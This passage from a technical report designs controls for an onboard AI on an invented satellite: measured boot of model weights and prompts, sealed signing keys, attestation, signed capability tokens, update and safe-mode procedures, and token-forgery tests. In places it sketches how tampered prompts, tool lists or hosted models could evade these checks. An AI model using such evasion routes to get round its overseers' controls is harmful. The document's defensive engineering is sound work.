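| Flight software | 230 | 17 × 202 + 230 = 3,664 → 664 | 17 × 546 + 230 = 9,512 → 512 |

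The operating system and the flight software are the same in both columns, but the register never returns to its approved values because each value depends on the one before. The final value also depends on the loading order. If the four approved components loaded with the configuration and the operating system swapped, the register would end at 160.

A hostile program that runs late in the altered sequence might try to restore the register to its expected value. This is easy with the toy rule. When the register holds 546, the program extends it with 382 instead of 230 and gets 664. With a real hash such as SHA-256, the program would need to find an input that produces one particular 256-bit result, which is infeasible.

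The method fails if an attacker controls the code that makes the first measurement. That code could send the TPM the numbers 412, 87, 655 and 230 without loading any of the approved software, and the register would read 664. This is why Osborn and Challener say the first code to run should be completely write-protected.

### Sealing a key to the approved value

Before launch, engineers calculate the final register value for the approved software, which is 664 in the example. They have the TPM create a key with a policy that allows its use only when the register holds 664. The TPM encrypts the key and returns an encrypted package, which can be kept in ordinary storage because only that TPM can decrypt it.

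At each start-up, the software sends the package to the TPM to get the key. The TPM releases the key if the register holds 664, but not if it holds 512, as it does after a start with the altered configuration. Microsoft's BitLocker protects laptops this way. Osborn and Challener describe how the disk stays encrypted if malware has changed the boot loader or the firmware.

The current version, TPM 2.0, allows policies that combine conditions with "and" and "or". For example, a designer could let the issuing key work with either the main software image or an approved backup.

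The TPM can either release a sealed key into the computer's memory or keep the key inside and sign tokens on request. If the policy program holds the key in memory, an attacker who takes over that program can copy the key and use it to make valid tokens even after the satellite restarts with clean software. If the key stays inside the TPM, the attacker can request signatures only while in control of the program. Keeping the key inside is better for thruster tokens, which the policy computer issues rarely enough for the TPM, which is slow, to handle.

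Releasing the key to the policy program has one small advantage over keeping it inside the TPM. Once the policy program has the key, it can extend the register again with an agreed value, so that no program that starts later can get the key released. If the key stays inside the TPM, extending the register would lock out the policy program too, so the operating system has to control which programs may send commands to the TPM.

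### Reporting the measurements to the ground

Sealing takes effect onboard without anyone's help. Operators on the ground still want to know what started, especially before they sign a standing permission that will last for weeks. Attestation gives them a signed report:

1. The ground station sends the satellite a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before.
2. The TPM hashes the register values together with the nonce and signs the result with a key that it uses only for such reports.
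3. The satellite sends back the signed report.
4. The ground station checks the signature, the nonce and the register values.

Without the nonce, compromised software could record a good report and send it again later. The nonce must also be unpredictable. If the ground used 1, 2, 3 and so on, an attacker with brief access to the satellite could collect signed reports for future numbers while the approved software was running, and send them after altering that software.

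From a report of 512, the operators can tell that something is wrong, but not which component changed. The computer therefore also keeps a log of the individual measurements. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, explains that a checker can compare this log with the registers. In the example, the satellite sends the log 412, 519, 655, 230. The operators repeat the arithmetic and get 512, which matches the signed value, so they know that the log is genuine and that the configuration changed. If a hostile program had changed 519 to 87 in the log, the arithmetic would give 664, which doesn't match the signed value.

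The operators need a correct list of approved values to compare against. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed identity standard for AI agents, requires these values to come from trustworthy sources and be kept up to date. An operator with an outdated list would reject a satellite that had correctly installed newer software.

A compromised computer could also pass the nonce to a healthy one, such as an identical spare, and return the healthy computer's report as its own. Operators should therefore record which signing key belongs to which TPM before launch. *T-Edge* (2024), a design for edge computers, also ties the report to an encrypted channel. The remote user sends a temporary public key as the challenge, and the exchange sets up the channel with the device that answered. Operators could send a new key or policy through such a channel and know that it reaches the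 computer that made the report.

Attestation alone doesn't stop altered software. Operators have to act on the report, for instance by refusing to sign new permissions, and they can't do that until the next contact. *AegisSat* (Li, Novruzov and colleagues, 2026) lists attestation for long missions without ground oversight as an open research problem.

### Which AI files to measure

Program code determines most of what conventional flight software does. An AI system's behaviour also depends on several data files, and replacing any of them can change what the spacecraft does.

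| File | What a replaced copy could do |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Change every decision, or only those that follow a particular image |
| Inference code, which runs the model | Alter the model's inputs or outputs |
| System prompt, the model's standing instructions | Give the model a different goal or remove a restriction |
| Tool list | Offer a command the model should never have, or attach a harmless name to a dangerous one |
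| Command policy | Raise the burn limit from 0.5 m/s to 50 m/s |
| Token-checking keys | Make the executor accept tokens from an attacker |

The token-checking keys are public, but the executor still has to know that they are the right ones.

If the AI runs on a programmable chip, part of the AI may be a circuit instead of a program. The file that describes the circuit, called a bitstream, belongs on the list too. The Aerospace Corporation warns that buying such a chip from a trusted factory doesn't prove that the bitstream loaded onto it is genuine.

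Signing the program does not protect these files unless the program checks them. Suppose the policy computer runs a correctly signed program that reads its burn limit from a separate file, and someone changes that limit from 0.5 to 50. The program's signature is still valid because it covers only the program's own bytes, and the program applies the new limit.

Measuring a small file is simple. The tpm2-tools command *tpm2_pcrevent(1)* hashes a file and extends a chosen register with the result. Model weights are harder to measure because of their size. A model with 4 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 2 GB, and sending that to the TPM at an illustrative 1 MB per second would take 33 minutes. The main processor should instead hash the weights, which would take 10 seconds at an illustrative 200 MB per second, and send the TPM only the result. The hashing program must itself be part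 of the measured chain, and it should hash the copy in memory that the model will use, since someone could swap the file between the check and the loading.

Designers can limit the boot chain's measurements to the standing instructions, which rarely change, and let task prompts arrive later as ordinary input. If the sealed value also covered the task prompts that operators upload to a system like NAVI-Orbital, every new task would lock the keys at the next restart. A hostile task prompt can still mislead the model, but the capability tokens limit what the model can then do.

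### ARIA's manifest

ARIA, the unflown prototype, treats the rules around its model as part of the boot image. dsremo argues that signing programs protects the code but not the behaviour that other files define. ARIA's manifest therefore protects a folder that includes the constitution, the system prompt, the roles and permissions, and the public keys of authorised people.

That covers the prompt, the policy and at least some of the keys in the table reasonably well. But the folder as described doesn't contain ARIA's program code, which is elsewhere in the repository. The manifest therefore protects the rules but not the code that applies them, which is the opposite of the gap in a signed program. Some other check has to protect the code, which includes the function that checks the manifest, because an attacker who can edit the code can delete that function.

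The real TPM still on dsremo's roadmap would close this gap if earlier stages measured the code before it ran. The design will then need to change, because the folder includes the expected register values. A register can't cover a file that contains that register's expected value, since writing the value into the file changes the file's hash. Either that file needs a separate register, or the expected values can stay on the ground, where the comparison is more trustworthy.

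A TPM would not detect a change to ARIA's cloud-hosted language model. The spacecraft can measure the service's address, the name of the requested model and the key that identifies the server, but all three would stay the same if the provider installed new weights.

Two partial remedies exist. ARIA is designed to rerun a fixed set of more than 200 safety scenarios at regular intervals and enter safe mode if the results diverge by more than 1%. This could reveal that the hosted model has changed, but a model that differs only in situations outside the set would pass. Alternatively, the provider could measure the model on its own protected hardware and send a signed report. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) gives the highest of four assurance levels to AI agents that run in this kind of measured, isolated environment, which some cloud processors now offer. The operator would then rely on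 a second chain of trust, in a data centre it doesn't control, and would need a new report whenever the provider restarted the service.

### Linking the tokens to the boot chain

On the invented satellite, three computers take part in a burn, and each needs its own boot chain.

The designers seal the policy computer's issuing key to the measurements of its software and its command policy. If either has changed, the TPM won't sign and the policy computer can't issue tokens. The ground can still sign tokens with its own key.

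The AI computer runs the manoeuvre planner, which proves its identity with a private key. If the designers seal that key to the measurements of the weights, inference code, system prompt and tool list, an altered AI system can't prove that it is the approved planner. The policy computer should require this proof before it issues a token. Ganesan proposes a similar rule for AI agents in the cloud, where the hardware releases keys only to an environment whose measurements match. That design has not been fully implemented yet, so its security is supported by arguments rather than tests.

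The executor doesn't need a secret to open the valve, so locking a key wouldn't stop a program that had been altered to skip the token check. The executor instead needs verified boot and a valve that stays closed until approved code is running.

The next table compares the satellite with tokens alone, with a boot chain alone, and with both. With the boot chain alone, every computer checks its software at start-up, but the thruster executes any command it receives.

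| Event | Tokens only | Boot chain only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone raises the burn limit in the stored policy | The policy computer issues genuine tokens for oversized burns | The check detects the change, but other programs can still fire the thruster | The issuing key stays locked |
| An attacker takes over the camera software while it is running | The executor refuses its commands | The thruster fires | The executor refuses its commands |
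| An attacker takes over the policy program while it is running | The attacker gets valid tokens | The thruster fires | The attacker gets valid tokens |
| The approved model plans a bad burn within its limits | The thruster fires | The thruster fires | The thruster fires |

Limits stored in the executor, such as the 30-day cap, would reduce the damage in the first and third rows, so the most important limits belong in the executor even when the satellite has both controls.

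Even with both in place, an unexpected but harmless change, such as a corrected spelling in the system prompt, locks the planner's key just as an attack would.

### Choosing the hardware

Hussmann (2026) writes in *Making Satellite Infrastructure Trustworthy with TCG Standards* that trusted computing is still relatively unfamiliar to the satellite community, although more satellite builders are starting to use TPMs. Hussmann was speaking for the Trusted Computing Group, the industry consortium that publishes the TPM specification, so the claim of growing adoption deserves some caution. Designers can choose from four main kinds of hardware, or combine them.

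| Hardware | What it contributes | Main weakness here |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted platform module | Registers, sealed keys and signed reports | Depends on the main processor to send honest measurements |
| Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) | Keys that depend on the software that started, with very little hardware | Any change to an early stage changes every later key |
| Secure element | Strong storage for keys | Usually can't tell what software is asking |
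| Programmable chip with built-in boot checks | Refusal to start unsigned software or circuits | Refusing bad code doesn't by itself seal a key |

**Trusted platform modules (TPMs).** The Trusted Computing Group wanted a chip that would add no more than a dollar to the cost of a PC, so it made the TPM passive. The TPM only responds to commands, and the processor has to measure the boot software. This is why a TPM can't replace an unchangeable boot ROM.

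TPMs also contain their own firmware, which manufacturers can update. Until recently, users could only assume that this firmware was the expected version. The Trusted Computing Group's *New TPM specification redefines firmware security for connected devices* (2025) announced a way to verify it cryptographically. Updatable firmware is hard to reconcile with SPARTA's requirement for hardware that nobody can reprogram, but SPARTA's definition of secure boot also accepts hardware that protects the root of trust from unauthorised changes. A project that wants to use a TPM should establish early which of these two rules its customer will enforce.

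The manufacturer SEALSQ states in its *QVault TPM 185 Technical Datasheet* (2026) that the chip follows revision 1.85 of the TPM 2.0 specification, supports post-quantum cryptography, and works from −40 to +105 °C on 1.62 to 3.60 volts. A temperature range doesn't indicate how well a chip withstands radiation, so a satellite builder would need radiation test results for the same part or would have to pay for the tests.

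**DICE.** This is another Trusted Computing Group standard, for devices too small or cheap for a TPM. Each chip contains a secret that only the first code can read. That code combines the secret with a hash of the next stage and passes on the result:

*s*₁ = F(*device secret*, H(*first stage*))

*s*₂ = F(*s*₁, H(*second stage*))

F is a one-way function that produces keys. The hardware then blocks access to the device secret until the next reset. The calculation resembles the TPM's register update, except that the result is secret. DICE doesn't stop an altered second stage from running, but that stage gets a different *s*₂, which can't decrypt the issuing key. DICE suits a small executor with a few kilobytes of code. It is less convenient for the policy computer, because the main and backup images would get different keys, whereas a single TPM policy can accept either image.

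**Secure elements** are tamper-resistant chips, like those in bank cards, that store keys and sign with them. A secure element can keep an attacker from copying the issuing key. But if it signs for any program that can send it a request, altered software still gets tokens. Designers then have to link the secure element to the boot chain, for example by having the boot ROM unlock it only after the ROM's checks succeed.

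Many onboard AI projects use SoC FPGAs, chips that combine ordinary processors with reconfigurable circuits. Li and colleagues compiled 42 implementations of AI for space on such chips. They found that AMD's Zynq UltraScale+ family was especially common and that none of the projects systematically addressed the platform's security.

Their own framework, AegisSat, uses the checks that these chips already contain. The boot ROM authenticates the first boot loader, which then verifies the operating system and the circuit configuration. One-time fuses store a hash of the owner's public key, so the chip can verify the key without needing room to store all of it. The chip uses stored version numbers to block old images. If a check fails, it falls back on a protected backup image.

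The researchers built a prototype on the ZCU102, a development board with a Zynq UltraScale+ chip. After burning the key hash into the fuses and switching on secure boot, they wrote a trusted program that controls which circuits may load into two reserved areas of the chip. The program runs in a protected part of the processor, away from ordinary applications, and decrypts and verifies each new circuit before the chip loads it, so checking continues after start-up. Loading averaged 495 milliseconds for a small image-classification network and 528 milliseconds for a simple shift circuit, over 25 trials each.

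Half a second is short enough for an update that operators schedule during a quiet period. The prototype is good evidence that a commercial chip can combine these steps, but the network handled only 6-by-6 inputs, and the board was tested only on the ground. Li and colleagues report loading times and circuit sizes but no attempts to start the board with altered software. They also don't connect the boot result to authority over commands, so a satellite based on AegisSat would still need tokens and a key that depends on the measurements. A TPM beside the chip could supply the sealing, as could a "firmware TPM", a program that does a TPM's job inside the protected part of the processor. The firmware version needs no extra chip but would not meet SPARTA's requirement for a separate computing engine.

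Other current chips have comparable features under other names. Intel's Stratix 10 and Agilex have a Secure Device Manager, which does much the same work as AMD's Configuration Security Unit. The words "secure boot" in a maker's document can therefore cover quite different protections, and a buyer comparing space processors should ask:

- Does the first code run from memory that nobody can change?
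- Who loads the root key, and does the hardware accept it only once?
- Do the checks cover the boot configuration and the circuit files?
- Can the chip seal a key to its measurements, or only refuse to start?
- Did the maker's radiation tests include the fuses and the cryptographic hardware?

The choice of root key also commits the mission to a signature scheme. SPARTA specifies P-384, which a large quantum computer could break, and if the hardware accepts a key only once, the mission can't switch to a newer scheme ten years later. A long mission could load a second, post-quantum key before launch, provided the boot ROM has code to check post-quantum signatures. Radiation-tolerant hardware for checking them is scarce, and Li and colleagues describe the design of such hardware for space-grade programmable chips as largely unexplored.

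### What can change after start-up

Matching measurements show that the computer started the approved files, but not that the model is safe. If people approve a model with a dangerous blind spot, the boot chain will accept it. The Aerospace Corporation makes the same point about signatures, which show who approved a piece of software and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it is harmless or free of flaws. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a proposed governance scheme for the identities of AI systems, argues that knowing an agent runs on verified hardware is not enough, and that other systems also need signed statements about its capabilities. For a spacecraft, the approval record could link each hash of the weights to the test results for that exact file, so that nobody approves a model based on its predecessor's tests.

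Attackers can also exploit a bug in the policy program after the boot checks are over. The register will still read 664, and the TPM will sign a fresh report confirming that value. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) assigns integrity at loading time to secure and measured boot, and integrity during operation to remote attestation. Remote attestation can fill that role only if something keeps measuring the software while it runs, because a report that repeats the start-up values is no evidence of what has happened since.

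SPARTA requires further integrity checks at points that each project defines, such as a change of mode. These checks work well for files that should never change. Model weights, for example, normally stay constant while the model runs, so a program outside the AI computer's control could rehash them every hour and compare the result with the approved value. The images, messages and task prompts that the model has received since start-up can't be checked this way, because they change all the time and have no approved hash. They can still affect the next command as much as a new system prompt would.

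## Handling failed checks, software updates and lost contact

When a token check fails, the executor drops the command, and when a boot check fails, the TPM withholds the sealed key. A technician can open up a computer on the ground that won't start, but nobody can do that in orbit, so a check that is too strict can cause the loss of the spacecraft, just as an attacker could.

### When a check locks out the operators

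Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe such a loss in *Toward Secure Operation and Management (O&M) of Satellite Constellations*. If radiation or a software fault disables a satellite's cipher hardware, the satellite can no longer decrypt commands, including those the operators would need to send to fix the fault. A boot chain creates the same deadlock if it blocks the only software that can receive a repair.

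Designers have often resolved this conflict in favour of access. Planta and colleagues report that, to keep missions going, designers routinely include diagnostic backdoors and "clear modes", which process commands without protection. CCSDS's *Space Data Link Security Protocol* (2024) requires the standard protocol for protecting radio links to support a clear mode as well as a secure one. By contrast, SPARTA's *SV AC 7* states that a spacecraft should have no mode in which anyone can switch off cryptography on the command link.

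A draft revision of the ECSS operability standard (ECSS, 2024) requires a spacecraft to stay safe for a specified time after a single failure without help from the ground. Operators must also be able to regain command access after every planned configuration change. No automatic reconfiguration may leave fault protection disabled, with an exception for an "ultimate fallback mode".

Much of the conflict disappears if designers separate survival from the rest of the mission. Pointing the solar panels at the Sun, heating the battery, listening for commands and sending a weak beacon don't require an AI. A small fixed program can do all four without tokens, provided its hardware connections allow nothing else. The executors can then refuse every other command for weeks without losing the satellite. The table applies this to the invented satellite.

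| Failure | What the satellite refuses | What it may still do | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed boot check | The failed image | Start another approved image or the recovery software | The ground reads the measurement log and uploads a repair |
| Failed token check | That command | Run other commands with valid tokens | The AI requests a new token |
| Unreachable issuer | Commands that need a new token | Use existing tokens until they expire, then survival functions only | The issuer restarts or contact returns |
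| Lost clock | Tokens that depend on the time | Survival functions, and ground commands protected by a counter | The ground sends an authenticated time |
| Lost key | Commands that depend on that key | Survival functions, and commands under a separate recovery key | The ground replaces the key |

One failed token check should not trigger safe mode, or any compromised program could stop the mission by sending a bad token. If the failures continue, the satellite can suspend the AI's authority, as AgentCap does.

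How operators replace a lost radio key depends on a choice made before launch. CCSDS lists three schemes. The satellite can carry every key for the mission, receive new keys encrypted under a preloaded master key, or derive new keys from a master key and a non-secret number sent by the ground. The second and third schemes save storage, but both fail if the satellite loses its master key, so the satellite needs more than one protected copy of it.

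Spare cipher hardware makes the deadlock less likely. Huang and colleagues used assumed module lifetimes to simulate a satellite with three functions and two cipher modules for each. Letting the functions share all six modules raised the chance that all three still worked, with the largest gain, 23 percentage points, after about four and a half years. The shared design also relies on the internal wiring that carries decrypted commands being trustworthy, so a satellite that used it would still need token checks at the actuators.

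### Radiation can make failed checks routine

A hash check fails if a single bit has changed, and the result doesn't show whether an attacker or a particle changed it. Take a 64 MiB software image in memory without error correction, and assume that radiation flips each bit with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ per day. Over 30 days:

number of bits = 64 × 1,024² × 8 ≈ 537 million

expected errors = 537 million × 10⁻¹⁰ × 30 ≈ 1.6

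chance of at least one error = 1 − e^(−1.6) ≈ 80%

Suppose the satellite stores three copies and may start any copy that passes its check. After a month, the probability that all three fail is about 0.8³, or 51%. The satellite would then have no usable image, even without an attack.

The upset rate is an illustrative assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. At a tenth of that rate, the probability of failure is 15% for one copy and 0.3% for all three. Real rates vary with the memory chip, the shielding and the orbit, so a project needs radiation test results for its own parts.

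Whole copies protect poorly because the satellite throws away 537 million bits when one is wrong. It could instead take the majority value of each bit across the three copies, as the executor can for its counter. This fails only if radiation flips the same bit in two copies. Each bit has a 30-day error probability *p* of 3 × 10⁻⁹, so the chance of failure is about

537 million × 3*p*² ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁸

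or one in 70 million. The same three copies that failed half the time are now almost certain to produce a correct image.

Error-correcting memory gets a similar result with much less storage. A common type adds eight check bits to every 64 data bits and can repair any single error in the group. The image has about 8.4 million groups, each with 2,556 possible pairs of bits, so the chance that two errors fall in one group is

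8.4 million × 2,556 × *p*² ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻⁷

or one in five million. These figures assume that errors occur independently. One particle can flip several neighbouring bits, so designers spread the bits of each group across the chip. The satellite should also read and repair its memory regularly, before a second error joins the first.

Error correction matters even more for the AI's files. At the assumed rate, a 2 GB set of model weights would accumulate about 48 errors in 30 days. A key sealed to the hash of those weights would almost certainly stay locked at the next restart, even though the model might behave much as before.

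Voting and error correction can repair an image, but they cannot confirm that anyone approved it. An attacker who makes the same change to two of the three copies controls the result of every vote. The satellite should therefore check the image's signature and hash after repairing it.

### Recovery software needs checking too

SPARTA requires boot firmware to enter a recovery routine instead of running data it can't verify. SPARTA leaves the rest of the routine to the designer. A sensible routine tries a second copy of the current software, then the previous approved version, and finally a minimal recovery program.

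SPARTA's *SV AV 5* describes that last resort as a "gold" image, which the spacecraft authenticates before use and stores in memory that hardware protects from changes. Encryption and authentication stay on while it runs. On the invented satellite, the gold image would keep the spacecraft in a safe attitude, report the boot measurements and accept signed repairs. It should not be able to unlock the key used to issue tokens, so that an attacker who forces the satellite into recovery does not gain the ability to fire the thruster.

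Complete older images take up a lot of storage. *SateLight* (2025), which presents an update system for satellite applications, reports that keeping one previous container image (an application packaged with the software it needs) took about 943 MB. The paper describes this as infeasible on satellites with limited resources, so its system stores only the previous application layer. That is enough to undo a bad application update, but the satellite still needs another way to repair its operating system.

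A backup may also be compromised before anyone needs it. Planta and colleagues describe how malware could move to a backup unit that is normally switched off, then fake a failure of the main unit so that the satellite or its operators switch to the backup. None of the three radios they examined had a resilient fallback, and only SatNOGS-COMMS checked its software cryptographically at start-up. They propose a supervisory system that can prove its own integrity and restore the rest of the satellite, but warn that it must not add to the risk of failure. The ECSS draft requires a way to load and check redundant memory before use.

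Clean program files don't guarantee a clean restart either. cFS reloads its programs unchecked, and it also has a Critical Data Store, which lets applications keep data through a reset. Vanlyssel and colleagues found that cFS may restore that data without independent verification, which helps explain how the hostile application in their experiment resumed its work after a restart.

Erasing all saved data would create a different problem, because the executor needs its list of used tokens and its 30-day total of burns. If a reset cleared that total, an attacker could get another 2 m/s of burns just by causing a reset. Records that restrict authority should survive every restart and be kept in storage that only the executor can write to. The satellite should verify or discard saved schedules, prompts and AI memory, since these can affect what it does next.

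### Grading safe mode

A satellite doesn't have to stop all its work over every doubtful reading. ARIA, the unflown prototype, has four levels of safe mode, which dsremo designed for crewed spacecraft. The last column gives one way the invented satellite could apply them.

| Level | ARIA's behaviour | Effect on tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reduced science | Switches off some science equipment and collects less data | Fewer imaging tokens |
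| 2. Reduced autonomy | The AI only advises, and the captain decides | Only people issue tokens |
| 3. Monitoring only | Monitors and reports, with no actuator commands | Executors refuse all tokens |
| 4. Survival | Runs communications and life support at minimum power, facing the Sun | Only the fixed survival functions run |

dsremo's reason for the levels is cost. Dropping straight to survival loses science, wears the reaction wheels and may take hours to reverse, which is excessive for a brief telemetry fault. The rules for moving between levels are part of ARIA's sealed constitution, so the AI can't rewrite them.

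Level 3's ban on actuator commands would need to be narrower on a real satellite. If no actuator received commands, the reaction wheels couldn't hold the satellite's orientation and the solar panels might turn away from the Sun. The ban should cover commands from the AI and the schedule, while fixed attitude control continues. To leave safe mode, ARIA also requires a physical key and two people. An uncrewed satellite has nobody to turn the key, so it could require signatures from two people on the ground instead.

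Attackers may also trigger safe mode deliberately because some spacecraft then reset their counters, relax time checks or accept more kinds of command, according to SPARTA. In a token system, resetting the executor's counter could make used tokens valid again. The Aerospace Corporation says entering safe mode must not disable critical security features. Each step down should therefore reduce what commands can do without making them easier to forge.

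### Updating without losing the way back

An update deliberately changes the measurements that the keys depend on. Suppose developers correct a bug in the invented satellite's policy computer. With version 1 of its flight software, the toy register from the boot-chain example ends at 664. Version 2 has a hash of 305, so the register ends at

17 × 202 + 305 = 3,739 → 739

If the operators only installed version 2 and restarted, the genuine new software would find its issuing key locked. They need to work in this order:

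1. **Sign.** The developers sign the image together with its version number. *CSUM* (2024), a proposal for CubeSat updates, points to Uptane, a framework for updating cars that divides responsibility among several roles so that the system can better withstand a compromise.
2. **Upload.** The satellite writes version 2 into a spare slot and marks it valid only after checking the complete image.
3. **Approve the new measurements.** Engineers calculate 739 from the files on the ground and send a signed approval. The satellite must not approve whatever value it happens to measure.
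4. **Reseal.** While version 1 can still use the issuing key, the TPM makes a second encrypted package that opens at 739. The satellite keeps the package for 664. If the key never leaves the TPM, the designers need to have given it a policy before launch that accepts any register value the ground has signed.
5. **Restart.** The boot loader starts version 2 on trial, with perhaps three attempts before it returns to version 1. It records each attempt before making it.
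6. **Confirm.** The ground ends the trial after it receives an attestation report of 739, sends a command successfully through the new software and sees it issue a harmless test token.
7. **Block older versions.** The satellite raises a protected counter that holds the lowest version it will start.

*Advancing Control Electronics for Next-Generation Astronomical Fiber Robotic Positioners* (2026) describes a working example of the upload step in a ground telescope instrument, where about 1,500 control boards receive updates over their data bus. After a corrupted update, a board finds no valid mark and waits for a new image instead of running the damaged one. The boards check images with a CRC-32, a checksum that detects accidental damage. Anyone can compute a matching CRC-32 for an altered image, so a satellite also needs the signature.

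Ground control must confirm new software because the software can't reliably check itself. Planta and colleagues warn that a faulty patch to the radio can permanently cut the command link. Software with that fault might pass every internal test and confirm itself, and the satellite would then never revert to the version that could receive commands.

Power can fail at any step. If the satellite writes each new record beside the old one, then switches to it with one small write, it still has a usable record after any interruption.

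| Power fails during | Condition afterwards | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | Satellite unchanged | Finish signing on the ground |
| Upload | Spare slot incomplete and not marked valid | Version 1 runs, and the upload resumes |
| Approval | Approval present or missing | Version 1 runs, and the ground resends if necessary |
| Resealing | Package for 664 intact, package for 739 perhaps damaged | Version 1 makes the new package again |
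| Restart | Version 2 on trial, one attempt used | Try again, then return to version 1 |
| Confirmation | Trial perhaps still open | The ground repeats the confirmation, or version 1 returns with its key |
| Blocking | Minimum version is 1 or 2 | Version 2 starts in either case |

This protection depends on the order of the steps. If the satellite deleted the package for 664 before the restart and version 2 then failed, version 1 would start without its key.

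The last step, raising the counter, needs the most caution. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes the same kind of counter for AI chips, which owners raise when they first install the new firmware. This is reasonable in a data centre, where staff can replace a chip that stops working. On a satellite, raising the counter that early would prevent a return to version 1 before anyone knew whether version 2 could receive commands. If it couldn't, version 1 might have been the last way to recover the satellite.

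Even after confirmation, raising the counter can block more software than the operators intend. If the satellite has only one copy of version 2, damage to that copy leaves it with only its recovery software. The operators should therefore first replace version 1 in the other slot with a second copy of version 2. The gold image dates from before launch, and nobody can update it. It needs an exemption from the counter, because raising the minimum to 2 would otherwise block it too. With that exemption, any flaw in the gold image lasts for the whole mission, which is another reason to keep it small and deny it the issuing key.

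Some faults appear only after weeks of operation, but waiting weeks to block version 1 leaves its known bug available to attackers. The operators can reduce this risk by giving version 2 a new issuing key and setting the executors to reject the old key as soon as the trial ends. Version 1 can then still start and keep the satellite alive, but the executors reject its tokens. After a few uneventful months, the operators can raise the counter to block version 1 from starting.

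### Authority during lost contact

Updates and approvals depend on a working radio link. Designers must decide in advance what happens to the authority that people last granted if the link fails unexpectedly. The onboard timer that measures time without contact should restart only after an authenticated command, and the AI must not be able to change it.

One option is to let all authority expire, so that the spacecraft stops doing anything that needs a token and waits. This limits the damage from a faulty AI, and a satellite that only takes pictures loses little by waiting. But a probe that must fire its engine on a particular day to enter orbit around a planet could lose its mission.

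At the other extreme, the last approval can remain valid indefinitely. The invented satellite's AI could then use up to 2 m/s of its 60 m/s every 30 days, or about 24 m/s in a year of silence. At that rate, it would empty the tank in about two and a half years without anyone reviewing a burn. The operators also could not correct limits that had become wrong as the battery aged.

The third option is a small set of commands approved in advance for this situation. For the invented satellite, the set could include low-power imaging and the survival functions but no burns, since collision warnings usually come from the ground. The probe could carry one token for its orbit-entry burn, valid only for the exact duration and within a short time window. A preapproved set is the best default because designers can examine each command, though it depends on their having foreseen what the spacecraft would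 need.

Das's Internet-Draft takes a similar position on radio transmissions. When a command link fades, it allows a short-lived set of limits on the beams, power class and mission phase, rather than indefinite use of the last approved limits. The transmitter's executor still checks the short-lived limits. If the satellite can't prove that they apply, the transmitter stays off or keeps to "the last safe pattern".

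The objection is that a silent satellite is much harder to rescue, because operators need telemetry to find out what failed. A satellite that has lost its clock or its keys may be unable to prove its authority to transmit, and would then go silent when operators most need its data. Das has good reason to keep high-power transmitters off, because they can interfere with other users if they transmit over the wrong territory. A weak beacon on an approved frequency poses much less risk. Designers can define that beacon as the safe pattern and limit its power in hardware, so that it works without a fresh token.

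### Watchdogs that switch security off

Planta and colleagues go further to preserve access by proposing watchdog timers that can disable security features in a controlled way after an attack or a failure locks operators out. The operators could then shut the satellite down safely or accept the risk of continuing without the lost protection. Operators may otherwise leave security features out altogether for fear that a fault in one could end the mission.

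An attacker can also make the timer expire by jamming contact with the operators. If the timer runs for seven days and the operators have four ten-minute passes a day, jamming all 28 passes takes less than five hours of transmission. The satellite then switches off its protection and may accept the attacker's commands. The CCSDS protocol can't prevent this, because jamming is outside its scope.

Huang and colleagues compare such a timer with an unauthenticated command that switches protection off at once. The timer resists forgery but may leave a damaged satellite uncontrolled for too long, while the command works immediately for anyone who discovers it. Their compromise is a command that takes effect only after a delay. The satellite reports receiving the command, and the operators cancel it if they didn't send it. With passes every six hours, a 24-hour delay gives them about four chances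 to cancel.

They argue that an attacker is unlikely to forge the command and also block both the report and the cancellation for the whole delay. That may be optimistic for some radios. Planta and colleagues found that the AX100, by default, won't start transmitting while it detects even a weak signal on its channel, so an attacker could block the report with a weak signal. Operators who never see the report have no reason to cancel, but they could send an authenticated cancellation on every pass anyway. A healthy satellite would obey it, and one with a broken cipher couldn't read it and would fall back as intended.

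A watchdog timer can restore contact without removing all protection. Huang and colleagues mention falling back to a preset key, which restores access without opening the satellite to everyone. The timer can also leave the token checks in place, because they don't depend on the radio's cipher. An attacker who made the timer expire could then communicate with the satellite but couldn't fire the thruster without a token. Only a failure of the executor would justify bypassing its check, and the ground needs a separately authenticated override for that case.

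## Testing tokens against forgery, replay and substitution

If the satellite's radio protection has failed or timed out, the token check may be all that keeps a stranger from firing the thruster. Engineers therefore need to attack the check before launch, using the executor hardware and software that will fly.

### Ten tests for one valve

The tests use token number 4182, which authorizes a 50-second burn by the invented satellite, and an executor that accepts token numbers only in rising order. On the bench, an inert gas can replace the propellant so that an unwanted valve opening does no harm.

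| Test | What the executor should do | Sign of failure in the log | Required evidence from the valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid signature: one bit changed | Refuse: bad signature | "Accepted", or a refusal at a later check | No current |
| Wrong issuer: genuine signature from the camera's issuer | Refuse: unknown issuer | "Accepted" beside an issuer with no authority over thrusters | No current |
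| Changed parameter: 500 s instead of 50 s | Refuse: digest mismatch | "Accepted" beside a command hash that differs from the digest | No current |
| Wrong device: token for thruster 2 sent to thruster 1 | Refuse: wrong device | "Accepted" in thruster 1's log | No current in either valve |
| Second use | Accept once, then refuse: already used | Two "accepted" entries for 4182 | One 50 s pulse |
| Expired counter: 4181 sent after 4182 | Refuse: old number | Accepted numbers that go down | No current after the burn for 4182 |
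| Excessive delegation: a token of depth zero passed on | Refuse: delegation too deep | "Accepted" for a holder other than the planner | No current |
| Two simultaneous uses | Accept one copy, refuse the other | Two "accepted" entries, or two refusals | One 50 s pulse |
| Reset during use | Treat 4182 as used after the restart | A second "started" entry for 4182 | Current stops at the reset and doesn't return |
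| Two encodings: "50 s", then "50,000 ms" | Compute one digest for both, so refuse the second as used | Two digests for one command, or one digest for two commands | One 50 s pulse |

Each bad token should have only one fault. If a token for thruster 2 is sent to thruster 1 but has also expired, thruster 1 may reject it because of the expiry, so the rejection doesn't show that the device check works. The testers need a test key to make tokens that are genuine in every other respect.

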